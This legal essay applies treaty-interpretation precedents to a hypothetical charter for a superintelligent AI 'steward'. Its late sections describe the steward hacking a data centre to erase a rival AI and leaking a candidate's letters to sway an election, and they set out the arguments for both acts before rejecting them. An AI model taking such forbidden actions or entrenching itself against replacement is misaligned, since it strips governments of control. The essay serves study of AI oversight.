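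The charter should therefore let the steward rely only on records that were open to every party before that party became bound. This would turn the existing concern about fairness to latecomers into a firm rule. The rule could exclude evidence of the real bargain behind a clause, which is sometimes in private messages rather than the official minutes. The parties could protect such a bargain by putting it in the text or in a joint explanation that they all accept when they conclude the charter. Under Article 31(2), such an explanation would be part of the context and would carry more weight than any minutes.

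The charter should forbid the steward to collect or search the private messages, because a rule about what it may cite would not be enough. Rosenne thought it came close to "a legal fiction" to claim that drafting records had not influenced judges who had heard long arguments about them. Likewise, a steward that had read all the messages might find a clause clear because of them and then justify its reading from the text alone.

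The drafters would also have to produce a better record than AI developers usually do. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to critique and revise its answers according to written principles. The paper compares writing those principles to passing a law, but finds that the process leaves no record comparable to legislative history. In one exercise it describes, about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements for such a constitution and cast over 38,000 votes, but the vote totals show only which statements were popular, not what the voters took them to mean.

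A company can explain or rewrite its own principles later, but the charter's negotiators will have dispersed, and some of their governments will have fallen. So the negotiators would need to record an agreed reason whenever they dropped a clause that affected the steward's powers. If they dropped a clause because they could not agree on what it did, a note that it was "deleted without agreement on its effect" would still be useful, because it would stop both sides in the banking case from citing the deletion as support for their reading.

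## A right the text does not mention: the 2026 right-to-strike opinion

Convention No. 87, a 1948 International Labour Organization (ILO) treaty on trade unions and employers' associations, never mentions strikes. The ILO is the United Nations agency for labour standards, and 157 of its 187 member states have ratified the Convention, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that the Convention nevertheless protects the right to strike. In its opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the Court applied almost every element of the Vienna rules to one short text. The steward would have to reason similarly whenever it considered using a power that the charter neither grants nor denies by name.

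### From disagreement to deadlock

Employers and workers have their own representatives in the ILO alongside governments and help draft and adopt its conventions, but only states become parties. The Committee of Experts, made up of twenty independent specialists, examines how states apply the conventions. Governments, employers and workers then choose serious cases to debate in the Committee on Standards at the yearly conference.

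The Convention does not mention strikes, but this caused little trouble at first. Wolters Kluwer's *The Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* describes a "culture of recognition" that gradually developed within the ILO. In 1959 the Committee of Experts saw only "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association, and in 1992 it concluded that the right of unions to organise their activities includes striking.

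Employers' representatives began to object in 1989. They disputed both the reading and the experts' authority to interpret the Convention. In 2012 they refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. Employers and workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the Committee on Standards examined none that year. The Committee has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on cases under the Convention.

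Negotiations failed, and in November 2023 the ILO's executive, the Governing Body, referred the question to the Court. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reports that the workers' group had asked for the referral with the support of 36 governments, and that the ILO had made only one before, in 1932. The first draft of the request also included the question of whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find a right to strike in the Convention. The Governing Body left that question out of the version it adopted, and the Court declined to restore it.

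### How "activities" came to include strikes

The Court went through Article 31 in order and then turned to Article 32.

| Step | Paragraphs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 67–68 | The absence of the word "strike" does not by itself exclude strikes |
| Ordinary meaning in context | 69–71 | Strikes can be "activities" of a union |
| Object and purpose | 72–74 | A right to strike serves freedom of association |
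| Subsequent agreement | 75 | None |
| Subsequent practice | 76–89 | No agreement, because some parties objected |
| Other rules of international law | 90–98 | Two human rights treaties support the right |
| Drafting records | 104–111 | Inconclusive |
| Other supplementary means | 112–138 | These confirm the right |

The Court repeated a test from its earlier cases, under which a reader may infer that a treaty excludes what it does not mention only if the treaty's text, context and purpose support that inference. The Permanent Court had taken a similar view of the ILO's treaties in 1922 and 1932, when it refused to treat silence about certain kinds of work as proof that the treaties excluded them.

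This answered the argument that the Convention excludes strikes, but it did not show that the Convention protects them. For that, the Court needed words that cover strikes, and it found them in Article 3, which gives workers' and employers' organisations the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". It took "activities" to mean any action in pursuit of an objective. A strike is a temporary stoppage or slowdown by workers to enforce a demand or express a grievance, so it is "capable of falling within" that meaning.

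The Court used the Convention's purpose to go further than the cautious word "capable." It concluded from the preamble that the Convention guarantees freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions and achieving sustained progress. Judge Cleveland, who voted with the majority, wrote, "Workers do not form organizations to play cards." Strikes are one of the main tools unions use to pursue these aims.

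Judge Tomka dissented, holding that the Convention protects the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of these organisations but not specific forms of economic action such as strikes (UN News, 2026). The words around "activities" in Article 3 support his reading, since they cover an organisation's constitution, rules, elections and administration, which are largely internal matters. In Qatar's case five years earlier, the Court had let neighbouring words narrow the meaning of "national origin". This time it gave more weight to Article 10, which defines an organisation as one that exists to further and defend its members' interests. A union can hardly do that without dealing with employers, so its activities cannot all be internal.

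That is a reasonable answer, but the same reasoning would also cover lockouts, in which an employer shuts workers out to win a dispute. The opinion does not mention lockouts, but Article 3 gives employers' organisations the same right to organise their activities, and a lockout is also an action in pursuit of an objective.

### Why a majority was not enough

The parties had never made a joint agreement about strikes, so the Court looked for agreement in their practice. By 2026 the ILO's Committee of Experts, its committee on freedom of association and five commissions of inquiry had all found a right to strike in the Convention. The Court first held in paragraph 83, in line with the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, that such views are not themselves the practice of the parties. They matter at this step only if states respond to them in a way that shows agreement.

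Most of the parties had accepted the reading, but a number had challenged it over the years, and some did so again before the Court. CEBRI's *O direito de greve* reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it, relying on the absence of the word "strike" from the text. The Court held in paragraph 86 that an interpreter cannot infer agreement when parties take conflicting positions, and it did not weigh the objectors against the majority. The Court also could not draw any conclusion from national laws and court decisions.

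The employers had led the opposition for more than thirty years, but they are not parties to the treaty, so their objections could not decide this step, although those of a few governments could.

### Oil Platforms and the search for relevant rules

Article 31(3)(c) requires the interpreter to take account of "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". Lawyers call this systemic integration. States are already bound by other law when they make a treaty, so an interpreter should try to read the treaty consistently with that law.

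Tribunals made little use of the provision until the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. American forces had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and Iran sued under a 1955 friendship treaty. The treaty allowed each state to take measures necessary to protect its "essential security interests". The International Court reasoned that the two governments could not have meant this exception to cover an unlawful use of force, so it read the exception in light of the law on self-defence and found that the attacks did not qualify. Iran still lost, because the attacks had not infringed the freedom of commerce that the treaty protected.

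Judge Higgins objected that the Court had used Article 31(3)(c) to bring in the whole law on the use of force, and that this law had displaced the treaty's own words. The danger is more general, because a resourceful lawyer can make many rules look relevant to a treaty. Those rules must themselves be interpreted with the help of still other rules, and Article 31 sets no limit on how far this process can go.

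An interpreter can limit the search by asking whom the outside rule binds. Völkerrechtsblog's *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026), by Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach, contrasts two answers. A WTO panel in a biotechnology dispute accepted only rules that bind every party to the treaty under interpretation. The European Court of Human Rights has let even instruments that do not bind the state before it inform its reading.

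In its 2026 opinion, the International Court allowed an interpreter to use a rule that does not bind all the parties to a treaty, provided the rule "expresses their common understanding" of the treaty (para. 90). The Court needed this test because no other treaty on strikes binds all the parties to Convention No. 87. It relied on the two United Nations human rights Covenants of 1966, one on economic, social and cultural rights and the other on civil and political rights.

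Article 8 of the economic Covenant expressly protects the right to strike, within the limits of each country's law. Article 22 of the civil Covenant protects freedom of association without mentioning strikes, but the committee that monitors it has interpreted it to include the right to strike for more than 25 years. Both articles also state that they do not authorise parties to Convention No. 87 to pass laws that would weaken that convention's guarantees.

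All but eight parties to Convention No. 87 have joined the economic Covenant, and all but seven the civil one. Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia belong to neither, so the Court examined them one by one. Comoros had told the Committee of Experts that its labour code followed the spirit of the Convention and recognised the right to strike. Kiribati had amended its strike laws after the Committee asked it to. Cuba had stated that none of its laws prohibited strikes. Saint Lucia had apparently said nothing, and the Court also treated this silence as a sign of acceptance.

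### An agreement by another route?

In paragraph 77 the Court described agreement through practice as a "common understanding of the parties". In paragraph 87 it found no such agreement about strikes, because some parties had clearly objected. Yet in paragraph 96 it found that the Covenants "assist in establishing a common understanding of the States parties" that the Convention protects strikes, although the States parties still included those that had objected.

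The majority has a good reply. Under Article 31(3)(b), practice counts only if it "establishes the agreement of the parties", so an open objection defeats it. Article 31(3)(c) does not contain those words. It refers to rules of law, and a state's treaty commitment is arguably better evidence of its position than what its lawyers say during a dispute. The Court also checked the commitments of the four states that opposed the right in the proceedings. Costa Rica and Switzerland had accepted the Covenant's article on strikes without reservation. Japan's reservation did not exclude the right as such, and Bangladesh had declared only that it would apply the article in accordance with its constitution and laws. The Court had also found the right in the Convention's own words before it turned to the Covenants.

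But the reply is insufficient, because a government can accept a right to strike under the Covenant and still deny that Convention No. 87 contains one. It may have good reason to, since the ILO's supervisors oversee the Convention and their authority was the real subject of the dispute. The Court needed evidence of what the parties thought Convention No. 87 meant, and it had just found that they disagreed about that. Cuba's statement that it did not prohibit strikes has the same weakness, because it describes Cuban law without interpreting the Convention.

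The economic Covenant can also be used to argue for the other side, because it lists the right to form trade unions and the right to strike in separate clauses. Its drafters would hardly have needed to do this if they thought the first right included the second.

Saint Lucia's silence is the weakest evidence. The Court did not explain why the circumstances called for Saint Lucia to react, and the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on practice warn against presuming that a silent state accepts experts' views. Writing in Völkerrechtsblog, Nippert and Geiersbach are more sympathetic to the Court. They argue that Saint Lucia was able to object for several decades, and that ignoring its silence would treat it as a bystander to its own treaties. But they also fault the Court for offering no theory of when silence amounts to consent.

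All four dissenters criticized this part of the opinion or the reasoning behind it. Tomka argued that "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) means all the parties, as the International Law Commission had originally understood it. He warned that the search for a common understanding becomes speculative without clear criteria, and complained that the majority had repeatedly treated inaction as consent. Judge Hmoud feared that states would be bound indirectly, against their will, by rules from another treaty.

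Judge Abraham thought the reasoning circular, because it rested on the views of human rights committees whose legal weight the Court had yet to establish. Judge Xue also thought the majority relied too much on those committees and too little on the texts of the Covenants. She called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Her criticism is harsh on the textual part of the opinion but partly justified for its use of the civil Covenant. Judge Tomka called that use "double-implication", because the reader must first read a right to strike into one treaty that does not mention it, and then use the result to read the same right into another.

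Judge Nolte, who voted with the majority, doubted that silence without any positive sign of consent could establish a common understanding. He would have considered the Covenants under Article 32, as supplementary means. Nippert and Geiersbach reply that this only moves the problem, but the move helps, because under Article 32 the evidence has less weight and does not have to prove what every party thinks. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, also accepts the outcome but argues that it needed stronger reasoning, consistent with the consent of states.

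So the Court largely used the Covenants to bring in an agreement that it had refused to find in the states' practice. Its conclusion can stand without that step, because it rests mainly on the word "activities" and the Convention's purpose. But for a reader who is less sure about "activities", the Covenants are not a good reason to set that doubt aside.

### What the drafters said about strikes

Some participants wanted the Court to give the drafting records more weight than usual, because the records show the views of employers and workers as well as governments. The Court refused. It also held that the Convention was neither ambiguous nor obscure, so the Court could use supplementary means of interpretation only to confirm its reading.

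The records begin in 1947 with a proposal from the American Federation of Labor, which included the question of how far the law recognised and protected the right to strike. The ILO's secretariat observed that this related directly to freedom of association. But the UN resolution that put the subject on the ILO's agenda did not mention strikes, and a later questionnaire to governments covered them only for public officials. Governments were asked whether the convention should state that an official's right to join a union did not prejudge whether officials may strike.

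Most governments that answered said yes, and a few went further. The Netherlands thought the convention should not deal with the right to strike at all, and Norway wanted to keep strikes strictly separate from freedom of association. The secretariat agreed with several governments that the new treaty "relates only to the freedom of association". It left strikes out of the draft and expected the conference to consider them under another agenda item, on conciliation and arbitration.

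The Court called the drafting records "inconclusive". Because most of the answers concerned public officials, it thought the drafters had left the general question open. Tomka thought the records left "little doubt" that nobody had meant to include a right to strike, and accused the majority of "cherry-picking", as Julia Emtseva recounts in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026).

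The records are stronger evidence against the right than the Court admitted, because the secretariat's sentence is not limited to officials. That sentence is not decisive, because a secretariat does not speak for the parties and postponing a subject is different from rejecting it. On Villiger's view of Article 32, the Court could have conceded that the records weighed against its reading and still kept that reading, since a meaning reached under Article 31 prevails. It might then have had to explain how sure it was that "activities" had only one reasonable meaning. Emtseva warns that other courts could copy the Court's approach, settling a reading under Article 31 first and then declaring inconvenient records inconclusive. Vice-President Sebutinde found the text so clear that the Court had no need to consult the records.

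### Confirmation from sources that cite each other

The Court instead found confirmation in the parties' practice. That practice had not established an agreement, but the Court could still use it under Article 32, where a significant majority of the parties is enough. In a 2015 statement, the government members of the Governing Body had recognised that freedom of association "cannot be fully realized" without protection for strikes.

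The Court also returned to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, this time giving them the "great weight" it had given a human rights committee's views in 2010. Judge Bhandari preferred "due weight", because the ILO's bodies work within a structure that includes employers, workers and governments. Tomka objected that states had persistently contested the Committee of Experts' position, and that the Court was in effect answering the question about the Committee's authority that the Governing Body had removed. Judge Tladi thought it premature to place such bodies' views under Article 32, because the Court had often relied on them without assigning them to any article.

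Finally, the Court surveyed regional treaties. Some expressly protect strikes, including the Arab Charter on Human Rights and the Charter of the Organization of American States. Regional bodies have read a right to strike into others. For example, the European Court of Human Rights found it in the freedom of association article of the European Convention, which binds 43 of the parties to Convention No. 87.

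This evidence is less independent than it looks. The International Court of Justice noted that the European Court had taken account of Convention No. 87 and the ILO's interpretation of it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had also cited the ILO's committee on freedom of association. So the ILO's bodies influenced the regional courts, whose rulings then helped confirm the ILO bodies' interpretation. Agreement among many institutions is weak evidence for an interpretation if they adopted it from one another.

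OnLabor's *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87* presents the Court's use of the Covenants as a template for arguing about other ILO treaties that some states read more narrowly than the supervisory bodies do. The opinion may not end the original dispute, because it does not determine the content or scope of the right to strike, or the conditions for using it. Governments and employers can therefore still argue about notice periods and essential services. The ILO announced on the day of the opinion that the Governing Body was expected to consider it, and any follow-up, at its November 2026 session.

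### May the steward disable a rival?

The invented charter does not mention other AI systems. Suppose a company in a member state, with its government's approval, builds a system almost as capable as the steward. The steward concludes that the new system will probably escape its makers' control within weeks. The steward could break into the company's data centre and erase the new system.

A lawyer for the steward could follow the Court's opinion almost step by step to argue that the charter's silence does not exclude a power to erase another AI system. Article 3 permits "such measures as it considers necessary", and erasing a system is a "measure" at least as clearly as a strike is an "activity". The measures must serve Article 1, which requires the steward to prevent catastrophic harm, and an uncontrolled superintelligence could cause such harm. Erasing it would also serve both aims in the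 preamble, because such a system would endanger peace and could take control of the future away from humans. States that created a superintelligent guardian would hardly expect it to do nothing while another system killed their citizens.

The lawyer might also find support outside the charter. Suppose 110 of the 120 parties had joined a separate treaty that required governments to shut down dangerous AI systems, and the other ten had never objected to the idea. Under the Court's reasoning about the Covenants, this could show a common understanding that dangerous systems should not be left running.

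A lawyer for the government would start with that separate treaty. It would show that states wanted governments to shut down dangerous systems, but not that they wanted the steward to do so. The government has a stronger outside rule in *Oil Platforms*, where the Court refused to read a clause about necessary measures as permission for something that general international law forbids. Under customary law, one state may not exercise its powers on another's territory without consent. States can give that consent in a treaty, but "such measures" is a vague way to give it. The government could argue that such vague wording should not give the steward a freedom that none of the states that created it has.

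The government could also appeal to Article 2, because permitting or banning an AI system is a political decision and the steward would be overriding one that a government had already made. The preamble provides the best argument. People can stay in charge of their own future only if they can replace the steward, which may require building another system of similar ability. The steward would see that system as a rival, so a general power to erase rivals could make the steward permanent.

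The government has the better case. The Court's generous reading gave workers a right and left governments free to regulate it, whereas a generous reading of Article 3 would give more power to the steward, which is itself interpreting the charter. The case is therefore closer to the 1950 opinion on the peace treaties, where the Court construed an official's power strictly. The steward would have a stronger claim if the rival had already begun to attack power stations or hospitals. Its duty under Article 1 would then require it to block the attack, which might involve disabling the part of the system carrying it out. The power to do this would be implied, because the steward's task requires it although the charter does not state it.

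A clause denying the steward any power whose existence is in doubt would settle the matter only if the drafters also defined doubt. The International Court found no ambiguity in Convention No. 87 even though four of its fourteen judges, and several of the parties, rejected its reading. A steward that applied the same standard could find Article 3 clear. The charter could instead provide that a doubt exists whenever, say, ten parties object to the steward's reading. It should require express words for a power as large as disabling other AI systems.

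The drafters should also list the outside treaties that the steward may use under Article 31(3)(c). Human lawyers have limited time to search for relevant rules, but a superintelligent system could compare every treaty in force. It would probably find one that supported its reading and had enough of the same members to suggest a common understanding.

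## An institution that reads its own mandate

A steward deciding whether it may erase a rival would be interpreting the limits of its own power. International organisations do this routinely, and they are the closest parallel in existing law to the steward's position. States create them by treaty, give them tasks, and leave them to work out from the treaty what they may do.

### Treaties that create an institution

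A constituent instrument is a treaty that creates an organisation and defines its powers. The UN Charter is the best-known example. The Vienna Convention's rules apply to these treaties, although Article 5 preserves each organisation's own rules.

In an opinion requested by the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Court of Justice (1996) described constituent instruments as "treaties of a particular type". They are agreements between states that also create a new legal body, with some autonomy, to pursue the states' common goals. An interpreter may therefore need to pay special attention to the nature of the organisation, the objectives its founders gave it, what it needs to work effectively, and its own practice.

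The Court gives an organisation's consistent practice unusual weight. According to *Treaties of a Particular Type* (2016), a study of the Court's case law, the judges treat that practice as decisive even when the organisation's members are not unanimous. An interpreter can use purpose to supplement the text, but not to contradict the practice.

Organisations depend on interpretation partly because their treaties are hard to amend. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Arsanjani (2019) observes in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes* that organisations interpret their treaties almost daily and that some of these readings amount to informal amendments. For example, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council decide on "measures" short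 of armed force, and the Council has relied on it to set up criminal tribunals, administer territories and impose sanctions on individuals. Article 3 of the invented charter also uses the word "measures".

The charter would resemble a constituent instrument, because states would use it to create a new body and give it a task. One large difference is that no government would be part of that body, the steward. Governments' delegates make up the General Assembly and the Security Council, so when these bodies interpret the UN Charter, governments are interpreting it.

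### A power the UN Charter does not mention

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. After this and other attacks on UN agents, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring an international claim against the state responsible, for its own losses and for the victim's. The UN Charter does not expressly authorize either kind of claim.

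In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges of the International Court of Justice first asked whether the UN could hold rights in international law. Its members had given it organs and special tasks, promised to assist it, and concluded agreements with it. The judges reasoned that the UN could not do this work without legal personality, so the members must have "clothed it with the competence required". This did not make the UN a state, still less a "super-State", but it could claim for its own losses, since otherwise 58 or more foreign ministries would have to act together to bring a claim.

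The claim on the victim's behalf was harder, because traditionally only a person's own state can bring one. The judges held that an organisation also has implied powers, which its treaty confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The power to claim for injured agents was essential because the UN sends people into dangerous places, and an agent who had to rely on a national government for protection might not remain independent of that government.

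Judge Hackworth dissented on this second claim, writing that "powers not expressed cannot freely be implied". He would have accepted an implied power only if the UN needed it to exercise a power that the Charter expressly granted. The majority instead inferred powers from the UN's functions as a whole. That approach is fairly safe for a narrow duty such as protecting relief workers, which implies only a few powers, but a duty to prevent catastrophe could imply almost any power.

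Miles, who takes a narrow view of effectiveness, doubts that judges find such powers by interpreting treaties, because hardly any power is so essential that an organisation's treaty would fail without it. On this view, the powers come from wider assumptions about what states wanted when they created the body. States that set up a court expect it to act like one, so it has a court's usual powers unless its treaty excludes them. Gardiner still treats implying powers as a matter of interpretation, but accepts that an organisation's constitution may call for implying them more readily than, say, a boundary treaty would.

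Miles gives the more candid account of what the judges did in 1949, but it would be a dangerous guide for the steward. Lawyers broadly agree on what courts do, but nobody has a settled idea of what a superintelligent guardian normally does, so the "wider assumptions" would be whatever the steward or its critics brought to the text.

### Who decides first

At the 1945 San Francisco conference, the drafters of the UN Charter considered who should interpret it. Belgium proposed sending disagreements between UN organs to the International Court. It also suggested letting a state ask the Court whether a Security Council decision in its dispute infringed its essential rights. The Soviet Union objected that the Council might become a defendant before the Court, and Belgium's proposals failed.

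The conference's legal committee instead recorded an understanding, which Arsanjani's report reproduces. Each organ would inevitably interpret the parts of the Charter that concerned its own work, but if a reading "is not generally acceptable it will be without binding force". States that wanted an authoritative reading could amend the Charter.

The international lawyer Louis Sohn later observed that practice had reversed this statement, so that a generally acceptable reading is now binding. The 1945 wording specified only when an organ's reading would not be binding. Under Sohn's version, a state can be bound by a reading it rejects, because "generally" means less than "unanimously".

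The Institute of International Law's *Limits to Evolutive Interpretation of the Constituent Instruments of the Organizations* (2021), a resolution by a learned society of international lawyers, follows Sohn's version. If an organisation's members generally agree on a reading, others should presume that it is valid and within the organisation's powers, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under the resolution, an organisation's reading must also be consistent with its treaty's object and purpose, and it may not violate fundamental human rights protected by international law.

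The International Court had gone further in 1962, in a dispute over peacekeeping costs. The UN had sent a force to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 and another to the Congo in 1960. France, the Soviet Union and some other members refused to pay for one or both. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which members must bear. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could act to keep the peace, and that it had to arrange the financing through special agreements with members.

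In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), nine of the fourteen judges held that the disputed costs were expenses of the UN. They noted that many national legal systems have a procedure for testing whether an official act is valid, but the UN has none, so "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". They presumed that a UN action is not *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, when the UN can fairly describe it as appropriate for one of its stated purposes, which they called broad but not unlimited.

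This presumption was less alarming in context because it covered acts that governments had approved and the host countries had accepted. The General Assembly had set up the force in Egypt without a dissenting vote, and the force entered with Egypt's consent. The Security Council had also first authorised the Congo operation without a dissenting vote, after the Congolese government appealed for help. Judge Spender agreed with the result but warned that majority rule could in practice let an organ act beyond its powers. He refused to treat such conduct as a guide to what the UN Charter means.

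### A mandate that did not stretch

In May 1993 WHO's member states voted to ask the International Court whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful, given the effects on health and the environment. WHO may request an opinion only on questions within the scope of its activities. Its objective under its constitution is the highest possible level of health for all peoples. The constitution lists 22 functions, the last of which is "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective".

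WHO's experts had concluded that medicine could not cope with a nuclear war, so the only treatment was prevention. In its resolution requesting the opinion, WHO said that prevention required clarity about the law. The International Court of Justice refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures to protect people if someone used them. But it held that the effects would be the same whether the use was lawful or not, so the question of legality was irrelevant to that work.

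The judges relied on the "principle of speciality", under which a state has general competence but an organisation has only the powers that states give it for particular purposes. They found that WHO had no implied power to address the legality of weapons, because such a power was not a necessary implication of its constitution. They also considered the UN system as a whole, in which the use of force and disarmament are matters for the UN itself. If a health agency could rule on any weapon that harms health, its specialised mandate would do little to limit its powers.

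The members' vote could not enlarge the mandate either. A majority that follows every rule of procedure can still act beyond the organisation's powers. The judges accepted that WHO was entitled to decide on its own competence first, as *Certain Expenses* allows, but disagreed with its conclusion.

This is the best precedent for anyone who wants to limit the steward, because the clause about "all necessary action" closely resembles Article 3. But the refusal had little practical effect, because the General Assembly had asked the Court a similar question, and the Court answered it the same day it refused WHO's.

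### What "thinks fit" left to Japan

Unlike the WHO clause, Article 3 is self-judging, since it refers to measures the steward "considers" necessary. Two cases about states show how much discretion such wording gives the actor.

A 1946 treaty regulates whaling, and the commission it created has banned commercial whaling since the mid-1980s. Article VIII of the treaty still lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions the government "thinks fit". Japan used this article for an Antarctic research programme with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling in disguise.

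In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court held that a government has discretion over whaling permits but cannot settle by its own opinion alone whether the killing is for scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. By then, Japan accepted that the Court could ask whether Japan's decision was objectively reasonable.

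The Court found, by twelve votes to four, that the programme failed that test. Japan had not shown that it had seriously considered killing fewer whales and using more non-lethal methods. It kept the same aims and targets even though it caught far fewer whales than planned, with 103 minke whales in one season and no humpbacks at all. This suggested that the science had never required the original numbers. After several years, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and neither concerned the programme's stated objectives.

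Australia had also relied on the whaling commission's resolutions in favour of non-lethal research, but without Japan's support they did not count as an agreed interpretation. *Treaties of a Particular Type* notes that the judges also found that the resolutions did not limit lethal methods to cases where no other method was available. The resolutions still had some effect because Japan accepted a duty to give them due regard, which made its failure to study the alternatives harder to excuse.

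### What "it considers necessary" left to Russia

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), one of the WTO's agreements, uses almost the same words as Article 3. Under Article XXI, nothing in the agreement prevents a member from taking action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Lawyers had argued for decades over whether anyone could review a government's use of this self-judging clause.

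*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first WTO panel ruling on the question, concerned Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine its security measures, and the United States took a similar view. The panel disagreed and divided the clause into parts. The panel determines, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency exists. The member decides which of its security interests are essential, but must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The member also decides whether its action is necessary, as long as the action is not an implausible way to protect those interests.

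The panel relied partly on the principle of effectiveness, reasoning that if each government also decided for itself whether an emergency existed, the clause's list of situations would not limit anything. Russia still won on this point, because the panel found that there had been an emergency in its relations with Ukraine since 2014 and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to that emergency.

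The words "it considers" give a state more discretion under a treaty. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court noted that a friendship treaty allowed "necessary" security measures but lacked the GATT's phrase "it considers", so the judges decided for themselves what was necessary. In 2008 the Court interpreted a treaty that let France refuse legal assistance to Djibouti if it "considers" that helping would harm its essential interests. The Court held that France had wide discretion but still had to use it in good faith.

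### Good faith as a standard of conduct

The Vienna Convention requires good faith both in performing treaties (Article 26) and in interpreting them (Article 31(1)). Gardiner calls good faith subjective, meaning that it is a quality of a person and not of an interpretation, and notes that evidence of bad faith is usually hard to find. If good faith means sincerity, the requirement is nearly useless for an AI system. People dispute whether such a system has beliefs at all, and a steward that sincerely misread its powers could do as much damage as one that lied.

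But Gardiner also finds that good faith sometimes seems to mean little more than reasonableness, and that judges sometimes link it to abuse of rights, which concerns how someone uses a right. On this understanding, an outsider can test good faith from conduct. The whaling judges held that a programme could count as research even if some officials had other motives, as long as the research aims alone justified its design, so they did not need to know what Japanese officials privately wanted. The WTO panel likewise asked Russia to explain itself and then checked whether the explanation fitted the facts.

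Under this standard, the steward would have to record, before it acts, the harm it expects, the evidence, the words of the charter it relies on and the alternatives it has rejected. Others could then check whether the measure fits the stated aim, and whether the steward keeps to the same reading of "interfere" when that reading is inconvenient.

The panel's plausibility test would be too weak because a superintelligent system could plausibly connect almost any measure to almost any danger. The test in the whaling case is better because it compares the stated aims with the details of what the actor did, such as how many whales it killed and what it learned from them. But the steward may control the evidence for this comparison, so the parties would need their own sources of information.

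### Could Article 3 permit the release of the letters?

The ordinary meaning of Article 2 forbids the steward to publish the candidate's letters before the vote. Only Article 3 might permit it, by allowing the steward "such measures as it considers necessary for the purposes of Article 1". The steward can draw an argument from each precedent.

| Precedent | What the steward could claim | The best reply |
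|---|---|---|
| Reparation, 1949 | Its duty is to prevent catastrophe, and releasing the letters is essential to that duty. | It is not essential if a private warning to governments might also prevent the war. |
| Certain Expenses, 1962 | The release serves a stated purpose, so others must presume that it is within the steward's powers. | Governments had voted for the UN's operations, and the host countries had consented. |
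| WHO opinion, 1996 | Preventing nuclear war is the steward's own task, as it was not WHO's. | A power to take necessary action does not remove the limits of a mandate. |
| Whaling, 2014 | Article 3 leaves the choice of measures to the steward. | Whether a measure is "for the purposes of Article 1" does not depend on the steward's opinion. |
| Russia – Traffic in Transit, 2019 | It needs only a real danger and a plausible link between the danger and the release. | The GATT clause expressly overrides the rest of the agreement, and Article 3 does not. |

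The last reply is decisive because drafters who want a discretionary power to override a treaty's other rules know how to say so. The GATT exception begins with "Nothing in this Agreement", and the whaling exception with "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention". Article 3 has no such words, so it lets the steward choose only among the measures that Article 2 leaves open to it.

The WHO opinion supports this reading by quoting a 1927 ruling on the commission that managed the Danube. The commission could use its functions to the full, but only "in so far as the Statute does not impose restrictions upon it". The UN's organs have read their powers generously, but even they have respected this distinction to some extent. Arsanjani finds that organisations have been cautious with provisions that specifically limit their competence.

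The ban does not make prevention impossible here. A candidate who wins an election does not usually take office that night, so the steward would still have time to show its evidence to other governments, help them prepare safeguards and press for talks, none of which is directed at the vote. The steward therefore cannot rely on the word "shall" in Article 1 to argue that the ban must give way because it makes prevention impossible. The release is unlawful under the charter, even if the steward is right about the candidate.

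### When the institution is stronger than its members

Suppose the steward releases the letters anyway and cites the presumption from *Certain Expenses*. The presumption would be almost impossible to rebut, because critics would have to show that the release was not appropriate for preventing catastrophe. They could hardly show this without predicting the candidate's behaviour better than the steward, which they cannot do.

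UN organs have had a similar freedom without becoming tyrannical. According to Arsanjani, legal limits on how they read their treaties have had little or no effect in practice, and the real check is that an organisation cannot work without its members' cooperation. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay for the disputed peacekeeping after the 1962 opinion, and the UN could not force them. When the Security Council's sanctions gave people no fair way to have their names removed from its list, several governments and senior UN officials pressed for reforms, and the Council passed further resolutions.

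A superintelligent steward might not need anyone's money, troops or staff, so it could carry on even if governments protested. It could also interpret its powers thousands of times a day, too often for 120 foreign ministries to follow. Presuming that an institution has acted lawfully is reasonable when its members can stop it if the presumption proves wrong, but they are less able to do so the stronger it is relative to them.

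The steward may be better than anyone at predicting whether a war is coming, but that expertise is not evidence of how much power the parties agreed to give it. So the steward's superior judgement, which defenders of the presumption might cite, is not a reason to trust it more than a committee of diplomats on the extent of its own powers.

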